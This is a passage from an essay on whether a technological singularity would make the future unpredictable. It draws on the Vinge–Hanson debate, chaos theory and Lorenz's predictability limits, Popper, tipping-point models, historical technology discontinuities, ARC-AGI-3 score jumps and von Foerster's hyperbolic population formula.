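*What is Vinge's principle?* limits the claim about exact actions to "rich" domains, where the weaker player's decisions are imperfect. An ordinary adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the game is not rich. A superintelligence could play no better, and its moves would rarely surprise us.

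Chess is rich, but it makes prediction too easy in another way, because its rules fix the goal and the available moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody can list the moves available to a superintelligence in the world. No rulebook states its goal, so anyone predicting the outcome has to know its values first, as the track hypothesis requires. And if several superintelligences of similar strength want different things, nobody can predict the winner from their goals alone.

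Machines that build other machines would face the same uncertainty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The agent can only check general properties, such as what the successor will try to achieve. The 99% chance of passing on the same values in each generation would depend on how good these checks were.

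### What no mind can do

In his comment on Vinge, the physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "predictable" means. Few events are certain, so predicting usually means judging some futures more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, a future is completely unpredictable only if people can do no better than pick at random. Mitchell Porter joked about this in one of the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, claiming that he had listed the possible outcomes of the singularity, flipped a coin, and confirmed that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible.

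Nielsen thought people could do better than a coin because the laws of physics exclude some futures altogether. One of his examples is the discovery in 1982 that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Quantum states can be added together, and any quantum machine has to treat a sum by adding up what it does to each part. Suppose a machine copies state a, producing aa, and also copies state b, producing bb. Given the combined state a + b, it must then produce

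aa + bb

But two copies of the combined state would be

(a + b)(a + b) = aa + ab + ba + bb

The results differ, so a machine that copies a and b correctly can't also copy their sum. The proof doesn't depend on how clever the designer is. It needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, and Nielsen inferred that people could find many more such limits by working out what existing theories imply.

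He made a similar argument about computing, where mathematicians have proved that some problems have no efficient solution on an ordinary computer. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2^n steps. A computer that is a million times faster can solve problems only about 20 units larger in the same time, and one that is 10^30 times faster, only about 100 units larger. If computer speed grew hyperbolically, the solvable size would stay modest until extremely close to t*.

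We can already know some limits on what a superintelligence could predict. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk, so even a superintelligence could not predict the ball's path beyond that point.

Vinge accepted part of Nielsen's argument. He had once suggested that after the singularity, people might get anything they could clearly describe and objectively measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could reach. Limits like these still leave an enormous range of possible futures. For example, a government can't forecast unemployment from the fact that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that people could say much about future social,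 political and economic institutions, since such forecasts are difficult even for today's society.

### From "unknowable" to "too soon"

Vinge told his critics that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that people could understand higher minds in a general way. He relied instead on his milder claim that superhuman progress would be "less knowable" than past progress. He still intuitively favoured the stronger claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He could now imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose "intuition" was extraordinarily good because of vast unconscious processing.

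Vinge later returned to the stronger claim. He told Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side" of it, and *The Singularity and Schools* (Socrates, 2012) quotes him as still speaking of "vast and unknowable change". He didn't give the missing argument in these interviews, so his milder claim of 1998 is the one that deserves defending.

If that claim is right, people could understand at least the outline of the outcome from a description. The future as a whole would then not be unpredictable in the strongest sense, in which no description would help. Some details may still be unpredictable in that sense, such as what it feels like to be a superhuman mind.

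An infinity in a growth formula also matters much less. The formula still gives no result after t*, but forecasts based on values, rules or physical limits don't use the formula, so they can continue past that date.

The range of likely outcomes could still be very wide. Hanson accepted this when he wrote that he saw no sharp horizon and that our vision "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He thought new kinds of minds might add somewhat to this uncertainty. Such uncertainty is a reason to analyse the future more carefully, but people who believe nothing can be foreseen may stop trying. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans had stopped, and were rebuking people who tried to analyse what might come after the singularity.

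In another post in the thread *Re: The Singularity*, Eugene Leitl told Hanson that even assuming people could make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth was dangerous, because it led them to believe falsely that they could plan sensibly. This is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but not to treat every future as equally likely.

None of these arguments shows that forecasts will arrive in time. After Vinge adopted his milder wording, Hanson wrote that the central issue was now timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's radical claim was that this was likely to happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Taken literally, fitting a billion years of change into three years would mean more than 900,000 years' worth every day. At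 that rate, even a clear explanation that took a week to read would be out of date long before the reader finished it.

Hanson asked why anyone should expect that speed. He read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and saw two problems. Human progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although brains had not become faster. Computers had then become much faster with little effect on the pace of progress, as Aghion and colleagues later noted. Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to make much difference, and that their effect might appear only above some threshold. This is possible, but it leaves open where the threshold is and how fast progress would be beyond it.

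Vinge replied that if he had to bet, he would pick a very hard take-off as the most likely outcome. His second choice was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage such complex software. He gave no calculation for either. Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge was not willing to defend his opinions about how fast those changes would be.

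## How forecast errors grow under different kinds of growth

Hanson and Vinge disagreed about how soon the future would become hard to foresee, but neither worked out how quickly errors grow as a forecast extends further ahead. This is easy to calculate for a growth curve. Suppose a forecaster has the right formula but has measured one of its constants slightly wrong. If prediction is limited by growth reaching infinity in a finite time, her errors should stay manageable under exponential growth and become unmanageable under hyperbolic growth.

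### A small mistake in the formula

If technology grows exponentially, a forecaster who overestimates the growth rate by ε will forecast too high by a factor of exp(εt) after t years. For example, if the true rate is 7% a year and she believes it is 8%, her forecast will be 11% too high after ten years, 65% too high after fifty, and too high by a factor of 2.7 after a hundred. Her error keeps growing, but it is finite at every date. If she can tolerate an error of a factor of two, her forecast is good for 69 years, and halving her error in the growth rate would extend that to 139 years.

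Those horizons are long because the growth is slow. If her estimate of the growth rate is 10% too high, her forecast will be too high by a factor of two after ten doublings, whatever the rate. Ten doublings take a century for a technology that doubles every ten years, and ten months for one that doubles every month. Kurzweil can therefore have a short horizon without growth becoming infinite, provided the exponential growth is fast enough.

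On a hyperbola the level is C/(t* − t). Suppose the forecaster knows C but puts t* too late by d. Dividing the true level by her forecast gives

(t* + d − t)/(t* − t) = 1 + d/(t* − t)

so the true level is above her forecast by the fraction d/(t* − t). In the table, the curve starts at level 1 thirty years before t*, and she is wrong about t* by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

| Time left before t* | True level | Forecast | True level is higher by |
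|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 10 years | 3 | 2.97 | 1% |
| 1 year | 30 | 27.3 | 10% |
| 5 weeks | 300 | 150 | 100% |
| 4 days | 3,000 | 273 | 1,000% |

At the start, her mistake amounts to misreading the current level by a third of one percent. If growth were exponential at a known rate, her forecast would still be off by a third of one percent after a thousand years.

An error in the measured growth rate also leads to a larger forecast error under hyperbolic growth than under exponential growth. A hyperbola that starts with growth of 7% a year reaches infinity after 14.3 years. A forecaster who measures the initial rate as 8% will predict infinity after 12.5 years, when the true level is 8 times its starting value. If the growth were exponential, the same mistake would make her forecast 13% too high by then.

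If a forecaster can tolerate an error of 10%, her forecast is useful until 10d before t*, where d is the error in her estimate of t*. Estimating t* ten times more accurately keeps the forecast useful until ten times closer to t*, but greater accuracy never extends it past t*.

So the strict view has some support here, at least for anyone who wants to know the level on a given date. But hyperbolic growth can make it easier to forecast when a given level will be reached. The forecaster in the table has the true hyperbola shifted by five weeks, so her date is off by five weeks whether the level is 100 or a million. Under exponential growth, a forecaster who mistakes 7% growth for 8% expects a thousandfold rise 12 years too early and a millionfold rise 25 years too early. A government that wants to know when to have its laws ready might therefore get a more accurate date if growth is hyperbolic.

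If the forecaster knows C and t* exactly, her forecasts are right for every date before t*, just as the driver in the traffic jam can work out exactly what speed he would need at 11:59. Before t*, hyperbolic growth makes forecasts worse only by magnifying errors already present in her estimates of C and t*.

Forecasters rarely know which formula is right, so an exponential forecast is only as reliable as the evidence that growth will stay exponential. A mistake about the formula can be worse than a mistake about a constant. Suppose growth starts at 7% a year and a forecaster assumes it is exponential, when the exponent p is really 1.1. After 20 years her forecast is only about 10% too low. After 100 years she expects about 1,100 times the starting level, and the true figure is about 169,000 times. Her error eventually becomes infinite, because the true level reaches infinity at a finite date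 while her forecast stays finite.

### Chaos without growth

Forecasts also fail where nothing is growing. Winds are about as strong as they were a century ago, yet nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the reason in simplified models of the atmosphere, where tiny changes to the starting numbers led to completely different weather later. His best-known model, from 1963, has only three equations and no randomness. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026), a set of lectures, draws the lesson that determinism and predictability "are not the same thing".

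In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical states grows exponentially at first. If L is the rate at which it grows, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent, an initial error becomes exp(Lt) times larger after a time t. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the resulting horizon, which is the time until the error reaches the largest size a forecaster can tolerate:

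T = (1/L) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

For example, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) reports Lorenz's figure that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double about every three days, which makes L about 0.23 per day. If forecasters know a storm's position to within 10 km and can use a forecast until its error reaches 320 km, the error can double five times, which gives them 15 days. Knowing the position to within 1 km would give them 25 days, and knowing it to within 100 metres would give them 35.

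Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the data extends the forecast horizon by ten days. By this formula, forecasting a year ahead would require knowing the storm's position to within far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. An exponential trend is much easier to forecast, because measuring its growth rate ten times more accurately makes the horizon ten times longer.

Hyperbolic growth is therefore not necessary for unpredictability, and neither is any other growth in the level. What has to grow is the error.

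### When better data stop helping

A horizon that grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks still has no upper limit. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some fluids do have a limit. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a small observational error become as different as two states picked at random within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

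This, and not the 1963 model, is what Lorenz was explaining in the 1972 talk that made the butterfly effect famous. (The butterfly came from Philip Merilees, who convened the session and supplied the title. Lorenz's own image had been a sea gull.)

A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. Forecast errors double faster in a cloud than in the storm, and faster still in an eddy. An error about the eddies soon leads to an error about the cloud, and then about the storm.

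Palmer illustrates the effect with a weather model that divides the air into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model follow smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

Infinitely many improvements to a forecast extend its range by only one week in total. Solomonoff's machines can complete infinitely many doublings in a finite time because the doubling times add up to a finite total in the same way.

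Palmer chose the factor of one half for simplicity, but the theory of turbulence gives a more realistic one. In a turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass on their energy at a rate that is the same at every size. An eddy of size ℓ turning at speed u has energy proportional to u² and passes it on in about the time it takes to turn over once, ℓ/u, so the rate is proportional to u³/ℓ. Because this rate is constant, u must be proportional to the cube root of ℓ, which makes the turnover time proportional to ℓ^(2/3). An eddy half as large therefore takes 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, times as long to turn over.

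Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, assumes that an error takes a time proportional to the turnover time to spread from one size of eddy to the next size up, each twice as large. If it takes exactly one turnover, an error in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest ones after

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 2.7

turnover times of the largest eddies. The five largest sizes account for 2.43 of this total and the ten largest for 2.68, so observing eddies 32 times smaller lengthens the forecast by only about 10%. The 2.7 is a rough figure, since Valadão and colleagues claim only that the horizon is of the order of one large turnover time.

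All this depends on small eddies turning over faster than large ones, which Lorenz made a condition of his result. If small eddies had too little energy to do so, each halving would add the same amount of time, and the horizon would again have no limit. With values chosen to resemble the earth's atmosphere, his model gave a horizon of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

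Meteorologists have accepted Lorenz's theory more readily than his model. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the model is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for an energy distribution that other researchers associate with three-dimensional turbulence. But the simulations of turbulent flow in *Chaos and predictability of homogeneous-isotropic turbulence* (Boffetta and Musacchio, 2017) confirmed the classical predictions.

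*The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) reviews the evidence on Lorenz's absolute barrier, which its title distinguishes from ordinary sensitivity to small errors. Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, imply such a barrier. But simulations and weather forecasts suggest that the atmosphere behaves as if it had one, at least for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but too large for viscosity to smooth out.

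For much smaller errors, viscosity matters and the logarithmic formula applies again, so better data would in principle extend the forecast without limit. Valadão and colleagues show that this is impractical, using the example of a 10-metre-per-second wind with eddies a kilometre across, which turn over in 100 seconds. By their formula, extending the forecast by another 100 seconds would require dividing the initial error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. The random motion of molecules would obscure the measurement long before it reached that precision.

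Weather forecasts have not yet reached this limit, so more accurate observations would still improve them. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) puts the limit at about two weeks, but cites an estimate that errors spreading up from small scales would start to dominate only if forecasters cut initial errors to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly found that errors already present at large scales may often be what limits regional forecasts.

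Selz and Craig also tested whether AI weather models reproduce the barrier. They started sets of simulations from almost identical conditions, with differences a thousandth of the usual size. In a physics-based model, the differences grew quickly around storms and spread across the whole planet in about two weeks. Some of the AI models showed no rapid growth, as if the atmosphere were more predictable than it is. In others the differences grew, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared on a different kind of processor. These models can forecast ordinary weather well, so a good forecasting record does not show where the limit of prediction lies. Similarly, a growth curve's fit to past data does not show how far ahead it can predict.

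### Technology is not a fluid

This applies to technology only by analogy. A chance conversation may change a researcher's project within days, the project may change a company's plans within months, and the company may change an industry within years. If small groups always changed course much faster than large ones, there could be a date beyond which no amount of detail about researchers would help forecast the industry.

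But nobody has shown that errors spread upwards through society in this way, or measured how fast they grow. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guaranteeing the decay of predictability "says nothing about the rate of decay". Meteorologists could estimate the rate because they had equations for the motion of air, but there are no comparable equations for invention. Many small surprises may also die out, because if one inventor drops an idea, another may soon pick it up. Even in air, some disturbances fade. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue in *Butterfly effects* that a real butterfly could not set off a distant tornado because friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale.

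Weather forecasters also know the climate, so even beyond their forecast horizon they can say that January in Moscow will be colder than July. Their errors stop growing once they are as large as the normal range of weather. A technology that keeps improving has no normal range to guide forecasts or limit their errors.

Weather forecasters can also estimate how reliable a forecast is. Palmer says they typically run 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. The weather is in a predictable state if the results stay close together, but not if they spread out. Relief agencies now send supplies ahead of a storm when the probability of extreme weather passes a set threshold. Technology forecasters can also run a model many times, but the spread of results means little if the model leaves out whatever will matter most.

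The analogy does suggest that the pace of progress matters in one way. If everything in research and industry happened ten times as fast, forecast errors would presumably also grow ten times as fast, and a ten-year forecast horizon would shrink to one year, whichever growth curve had produced the speed-up.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that history is unpredictable even if nothing speeds up. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. By 1957 he believed he had refuted them "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase from his preface that the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. The core of the argument has three steps:

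1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

An article on the economics site Mises Wire calls the second premise the key step. The usual reason for accepting it is that anyone who could state today a theory that scientists will discover in 2050 would already have the theory, so it could not be discovered in 2050. This would also be true in a world that made one discovery a century, so the argument does not depend on any growth law.

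The main objection is that people can predict a good deal about future knowledge without knowing its content. Someone who uses a computer to calculate the next trillion digits of π knows what kind of answer to expect and roughly when, but not what the digits will be. For decades, engineers planned on cheaper computing power before anyone had invented the chips that would supply it, and people forecast the scores of future AI systems in much the same way. The first premise is also too weak to support the conclusion. Knowledge may strongly influence history but not affect some parts of it, such as roughly how many forty-year-olds a country will have in thirty years.

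Popper's argument therefore rules out far fewer predictions than the phrase "the future course of history" suggests. It is strongest when the consequences of a discovery depend on what the discovery is. In 1900 a forecaster could have correctly predicted that physicists would soon know far more about atoms, but that prediction would have given her no reason to expect nuclear weapons.

This kind of ignorance matters sooner when the pace is faster. If discoveries with such consequences come once a decade, a twenty-year plan has to remain workable through about two of them. At ten times that rate, the number rises to about twenty.

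## Can steady acceleration cause a sudden break?

Nuclear weapons broke a centuries-long trend of slow progress in explosives. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares the power of explosives with that of the same weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

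Whether steady acceleration can cause a sudden break depends on what counts as a break. If breaks happened only when growth was heading for infinity, a steadily accelerating world would be safe from them.

### Four kinds of break

People use "discontinuity" to mean at least four different things, and a savings account can illustrate three of them. The first is a jump in level, as when an inheritance raises the balance overnight and it then grows at the old interest rate. The second is a jump in growth rate, as when the bank raises its rate from 2% to 10%, so the balance doesn't jump but grows much faster from then on. The third is a change of kind, as when the country abolishes money and the balance no longer measures anything useful.

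A hyperbola breaks at t*, where its slope becomes infinite, which can't happen with a savings account. Only this kind of break requires a finite-time singularity. In Hanson's growth modes, the growth rate jumps when the world economy switches to a much shorter doubling time. Vinge's comparison with the arrival of human beings describes a change in kind. Both changes can happen while every quantity stays finite.

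### How a slow push causes a jump

A small equation shows how a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of some system and r is an outside push. When r is 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1, because dx/dt is zero at both and x returns to them after a small disturbance. A tipping edge lies between them at x = 0. If a disturbance carries x from −1 past this edge, x continues to 1.

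If the system starts at rest at −1 and r rises slowly, by 0.001 per unit of time, the lower resting state moves up and the tipping edge moves down. They meet at the local minimum of x − x³, where the slope, 1 − 3x², is zero. This happens at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58, where x − x³ is about −0.385. Once r passes 0.385, dx/dt is positive everywhere below the upper resting state, which is then at about 1.15, so x must rise to that state.

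In the first 400 units of time, x moves only from −1 to about −0.5. In the next seven it passes 1. Its speed never exceeds about 0.8, so its slope never becomes infinite. The push doesn't accelerate either, because r rises at a constant rate. If r rose ten times more slowly, the run-up would take about ten times as long, but most of the jump would still take only about three units of time, so the break would look sharper compared with what came before.

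The jump is also hard to undo. Reducing r to just below 0.385 leaves x near 1.15, and x falls back only when r drops below −0.385.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, argue that a hyperbolic trend is a sign of a coming change of regime. That may be so, but a change of regime can also happen without a hyperbolic trend before it. In the example, x follows something close to a hyperbola for a short time, but only after the jump has begun.

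### When technology could behave like this

The equation applies to technology only if something keeps the old state stable and if change, once it has gone far enough, makes further change easier. Suppose x is the share of an industry's work that machines do unsupervised, and r is how good the machines are. Insurance, contracts and training all assume human staff, so a firm that switches early gains little. But each firm that switches makes it easier for the next one, because suppliers adapt and rules are revised. Steady improvement in the machines might then change almost nothing for fifteen years, then change most of the industry in the next two. If firms decide independently, by comparing costs, x is more likely to rise smoothly.

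Research could have a threshold too, since Yudkowsky's chain reaction requires each improvement to cause more than one other on average. If the average is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. If the average rose steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, a researcher would see modest benefits even though the average was already most of the way to the threshold.

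Nobody has an equation that gives such a threshold for an industry or a research field, so a warning sign that doesn't require an equation would be useful. The standard one is that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The table shows this for the equation. Recovery time here is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to about a third of its size.

| Push r | Lower resting state | Recovery time | Upward shock that tips it |
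|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| above 0.385 | none | – | – |

Because each disturbance lasts longer, random shocks pile up, and x also fluctuates more widely as r approaches 0.385.

This warning is not very reliable. Most of the slowing comes near the tipping point. At r = 0.3 the recovery time has only a little more than doubled, but a shock of 0.45 is already enough to tip the system. The warning can also be a false alarm, because fluctuations widen when the shocks get bigger, and some systems recover ever more slowly before a change that turns out to be gradual. Measuring recovery also requires a long record of the system returning to rest after many small disturbances. An ecologist may have such a record for a lake, but an industry adopts a given technology only once.

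### Jumps in past technology

The research group AI Impacts has made the most systematic attempt to find out from history whether technology often jumps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group collected around ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends, including the heights of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the price of books.

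The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken a hundred years instead of five, so the jump counts as 95 years. They recorded every jump of more than ten years and classed those of at least a hundred years as large.

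AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Many came from patchy records in which almost any new data point would have looked surprising. The researchers judged that only 20 were clear departures from an established trend, and 14 of those were large. Ten events caused these 14 large jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a superconductor from 1987.

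Several of these jumps had gradual causes. Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. Over the next sixteen years, their speed and range improved together. By the time they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across, they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing speed jumped all at once even though aeroplanes had improved gradually.

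Intercontinental missiles had to cause a jump for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it starts coasting at roughly 7,000 knots. The previous record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots, set by an aircraft. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump. A forecaster can therefore sometimes predict a sudden break by watching the quantity that causes it, if they know where the threshold is. In these two cases the threshold was the width of an ocean, which was well known.

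The size of a jump also depends on the trend people expected. The SS *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But it was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola fitted to the sizes of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general. That hyperbola goes to infinity in the late 1860s, but ships did not keep growing along it. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

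A jump in level may matter less than the change in growth rate that comes with it. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, and a forecaster who adds the jump to the old trend but keeps the old growth rate will underestimate later progress.

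About a third of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, clear jump. People had suggested these trends because they looked sudden, so the figure is a poor guide to technology in general, and AI Impacts treats it as an upper bound. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It finds big discontinuities in 12 of them (24%) and guesses that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These figures rest on one person's reading, mostly of Wikipedia articles, and the post acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. Still, both studies suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extraordinary.

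A commenter on the post thought the exercise missed the point, and asked whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the perspective of the Aztecs. The complaint is fair, because historians can draw a smooth curve through the growth of European shipping, but the Aztecs were not tracking that growth. People can get warning from a smooth trend only if they see it and understand what it will lead to.

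### When a test score jumps

AI Impacts included two measures of AI performance, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years in either. Scores on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, have changed much more abruptly. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in March 2026, when the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18% in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

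The scores then rose sharply. In July the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the neutral test setup, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, gives 81.2% as the best score on that setup in December, for Claude Fable 5.2.

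From March to September, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose at about its usual rate. Both records can be right, because a pass-or-fail test can turn steady improvement into a jump. Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right to pass. If it gets each step right with probability q, it passes with probability q^50.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of passing |
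|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 85% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 61% |

Improving from 80% to 90% on each step leaves the final score close to zero, but improving from 90% to 99% raises it past 60%. Someone who sees only the final scores will conclude that the system learned almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything at once.

ARC-AGI-3 is not that simple, since it also measures how efficiently a system learns, but its scores fit the general pattern. If success became steadily more likely, the odds would rise by a constant factor each month. Treated as probabilities, the scores give odds of about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, so the odds roughly tripled each month both before and after July. This is a rough check based on only three record scores, and poor results in the spring show that progress before July was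 uneven.

Some of the jump came from how people ran the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup because the software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept that reasoning and condensed older material to save space, the same model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first. GPT-6 Astra's score also rises from 62.7% to 99.9% with software that OpenAI designed. But the setup can't account for everything, since the neutral score had also doubled in six weeks, and ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "a meaningful step change".

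A jump in a pass-or-fail score can reflect a real jump in a machine's usefulness, even when the underlying skill has risen steadily, because many jobs are also pass-or-fail. An employer can't leave a machine alone with a 50-step task if it finishes only one attempt in 200, but might if it finishes most of them and someone can easily spot the failures.

### A Surge instead of a singularity

The philosopher Max More, who took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that even a real jump in intelligence would change the world gradually. He doubted that superintelligence would come quickly after human-level AI, but his main argument doesn't depend on that. He argued that a superintelligence trying to change the world would need money and the cooperation of other people and companies, and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Because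 it would be working with slower organisations, it would mostly have to work at their pace. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

A simple model shows the limits of this argument. Suppose new machines suddenly raise the amount an economy could produce, and each year the economy closes about a tenth of the gap between its actual and possible output. If possible output doubles overnight, actual output is 10% higher after a year and 63% higher after ten, so people would have time to get used to the change. But if possible output rises a thousandfold, actual output reaches nine times its original level after a month and 96 times after a year. Actual output never jumps in either case, because the delay turns the jump in possible output into a jump in the growth rate. Whether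 people can live with the result depends on the size of the original jump.

More's conclusion is safer if the economy can change only by a fixed amount each year, however large the gap, as it might if every change had to wait for the same few courts and building sites. Kurzweil's rupture also relies on fixed response times, but here they slow the change itself. This assumption is more plausible for factories than for software. In his replies to the discussion, Vinge predicted that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. His prediction fits a software update that reaches every computer in a week, but not a new power station.

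Institutions can also make a change more abrupt. When each organisation waits for the others to move, pressure for change can build until many move at once. Similarly, in a bank run, customers leave their money alone through months of worsening news, then withdraw it within days because they see others doing so. In More's view, organisations slow change, and he may be right about most of them most of the time.

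In the discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that a "resistive term" removes any singularity. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Power supplies fail, equipment breaks, and a small group that raced ahead of everyone else would still have to protect itself against "outraged humanity".

Resistance can keep growth finite without preventing an upheaval, as on the hyperbola that levelled off at 1,000, and it can even help to cause one. In dx/dt = r + x − x³, the resistive term −x³ stops x from growing forever, but it also creates the lower resting state that holds x back while r rises. Without this term there would be no jump, because x would have no resting state to leave. Similarly, a heavy cupboard stays still while someone pushes harder and harder, then lurches when the push overcomes the friction that held it in place.

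Vinge answered the rest of Benford's objection by saying that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people they left behind. He didn't say how they would get it. More had allowed for this possibility when he wrote that physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". If machines can already build and repair other machines when superintelligence appears, much of the resistance that More and Benford expected will be gone.

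## Has growth in human history been hyperbolic?

Over the last ten thousand years, the growth of human population and output has sped up far more than any single exponential allows. A hyperbola fits much of that record, and it fit world population well until the 1960s, but neither population nor output has followed one since. The most famous forecast from such a curve was that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

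### A formula for world population

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The power 0.99 is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a plain hyperbola, which is the p = 2 case of dA/dt = kA^p. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%.

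Most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because their members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and work together against nature. A larger population might then improve its own living conditions and grow faster.

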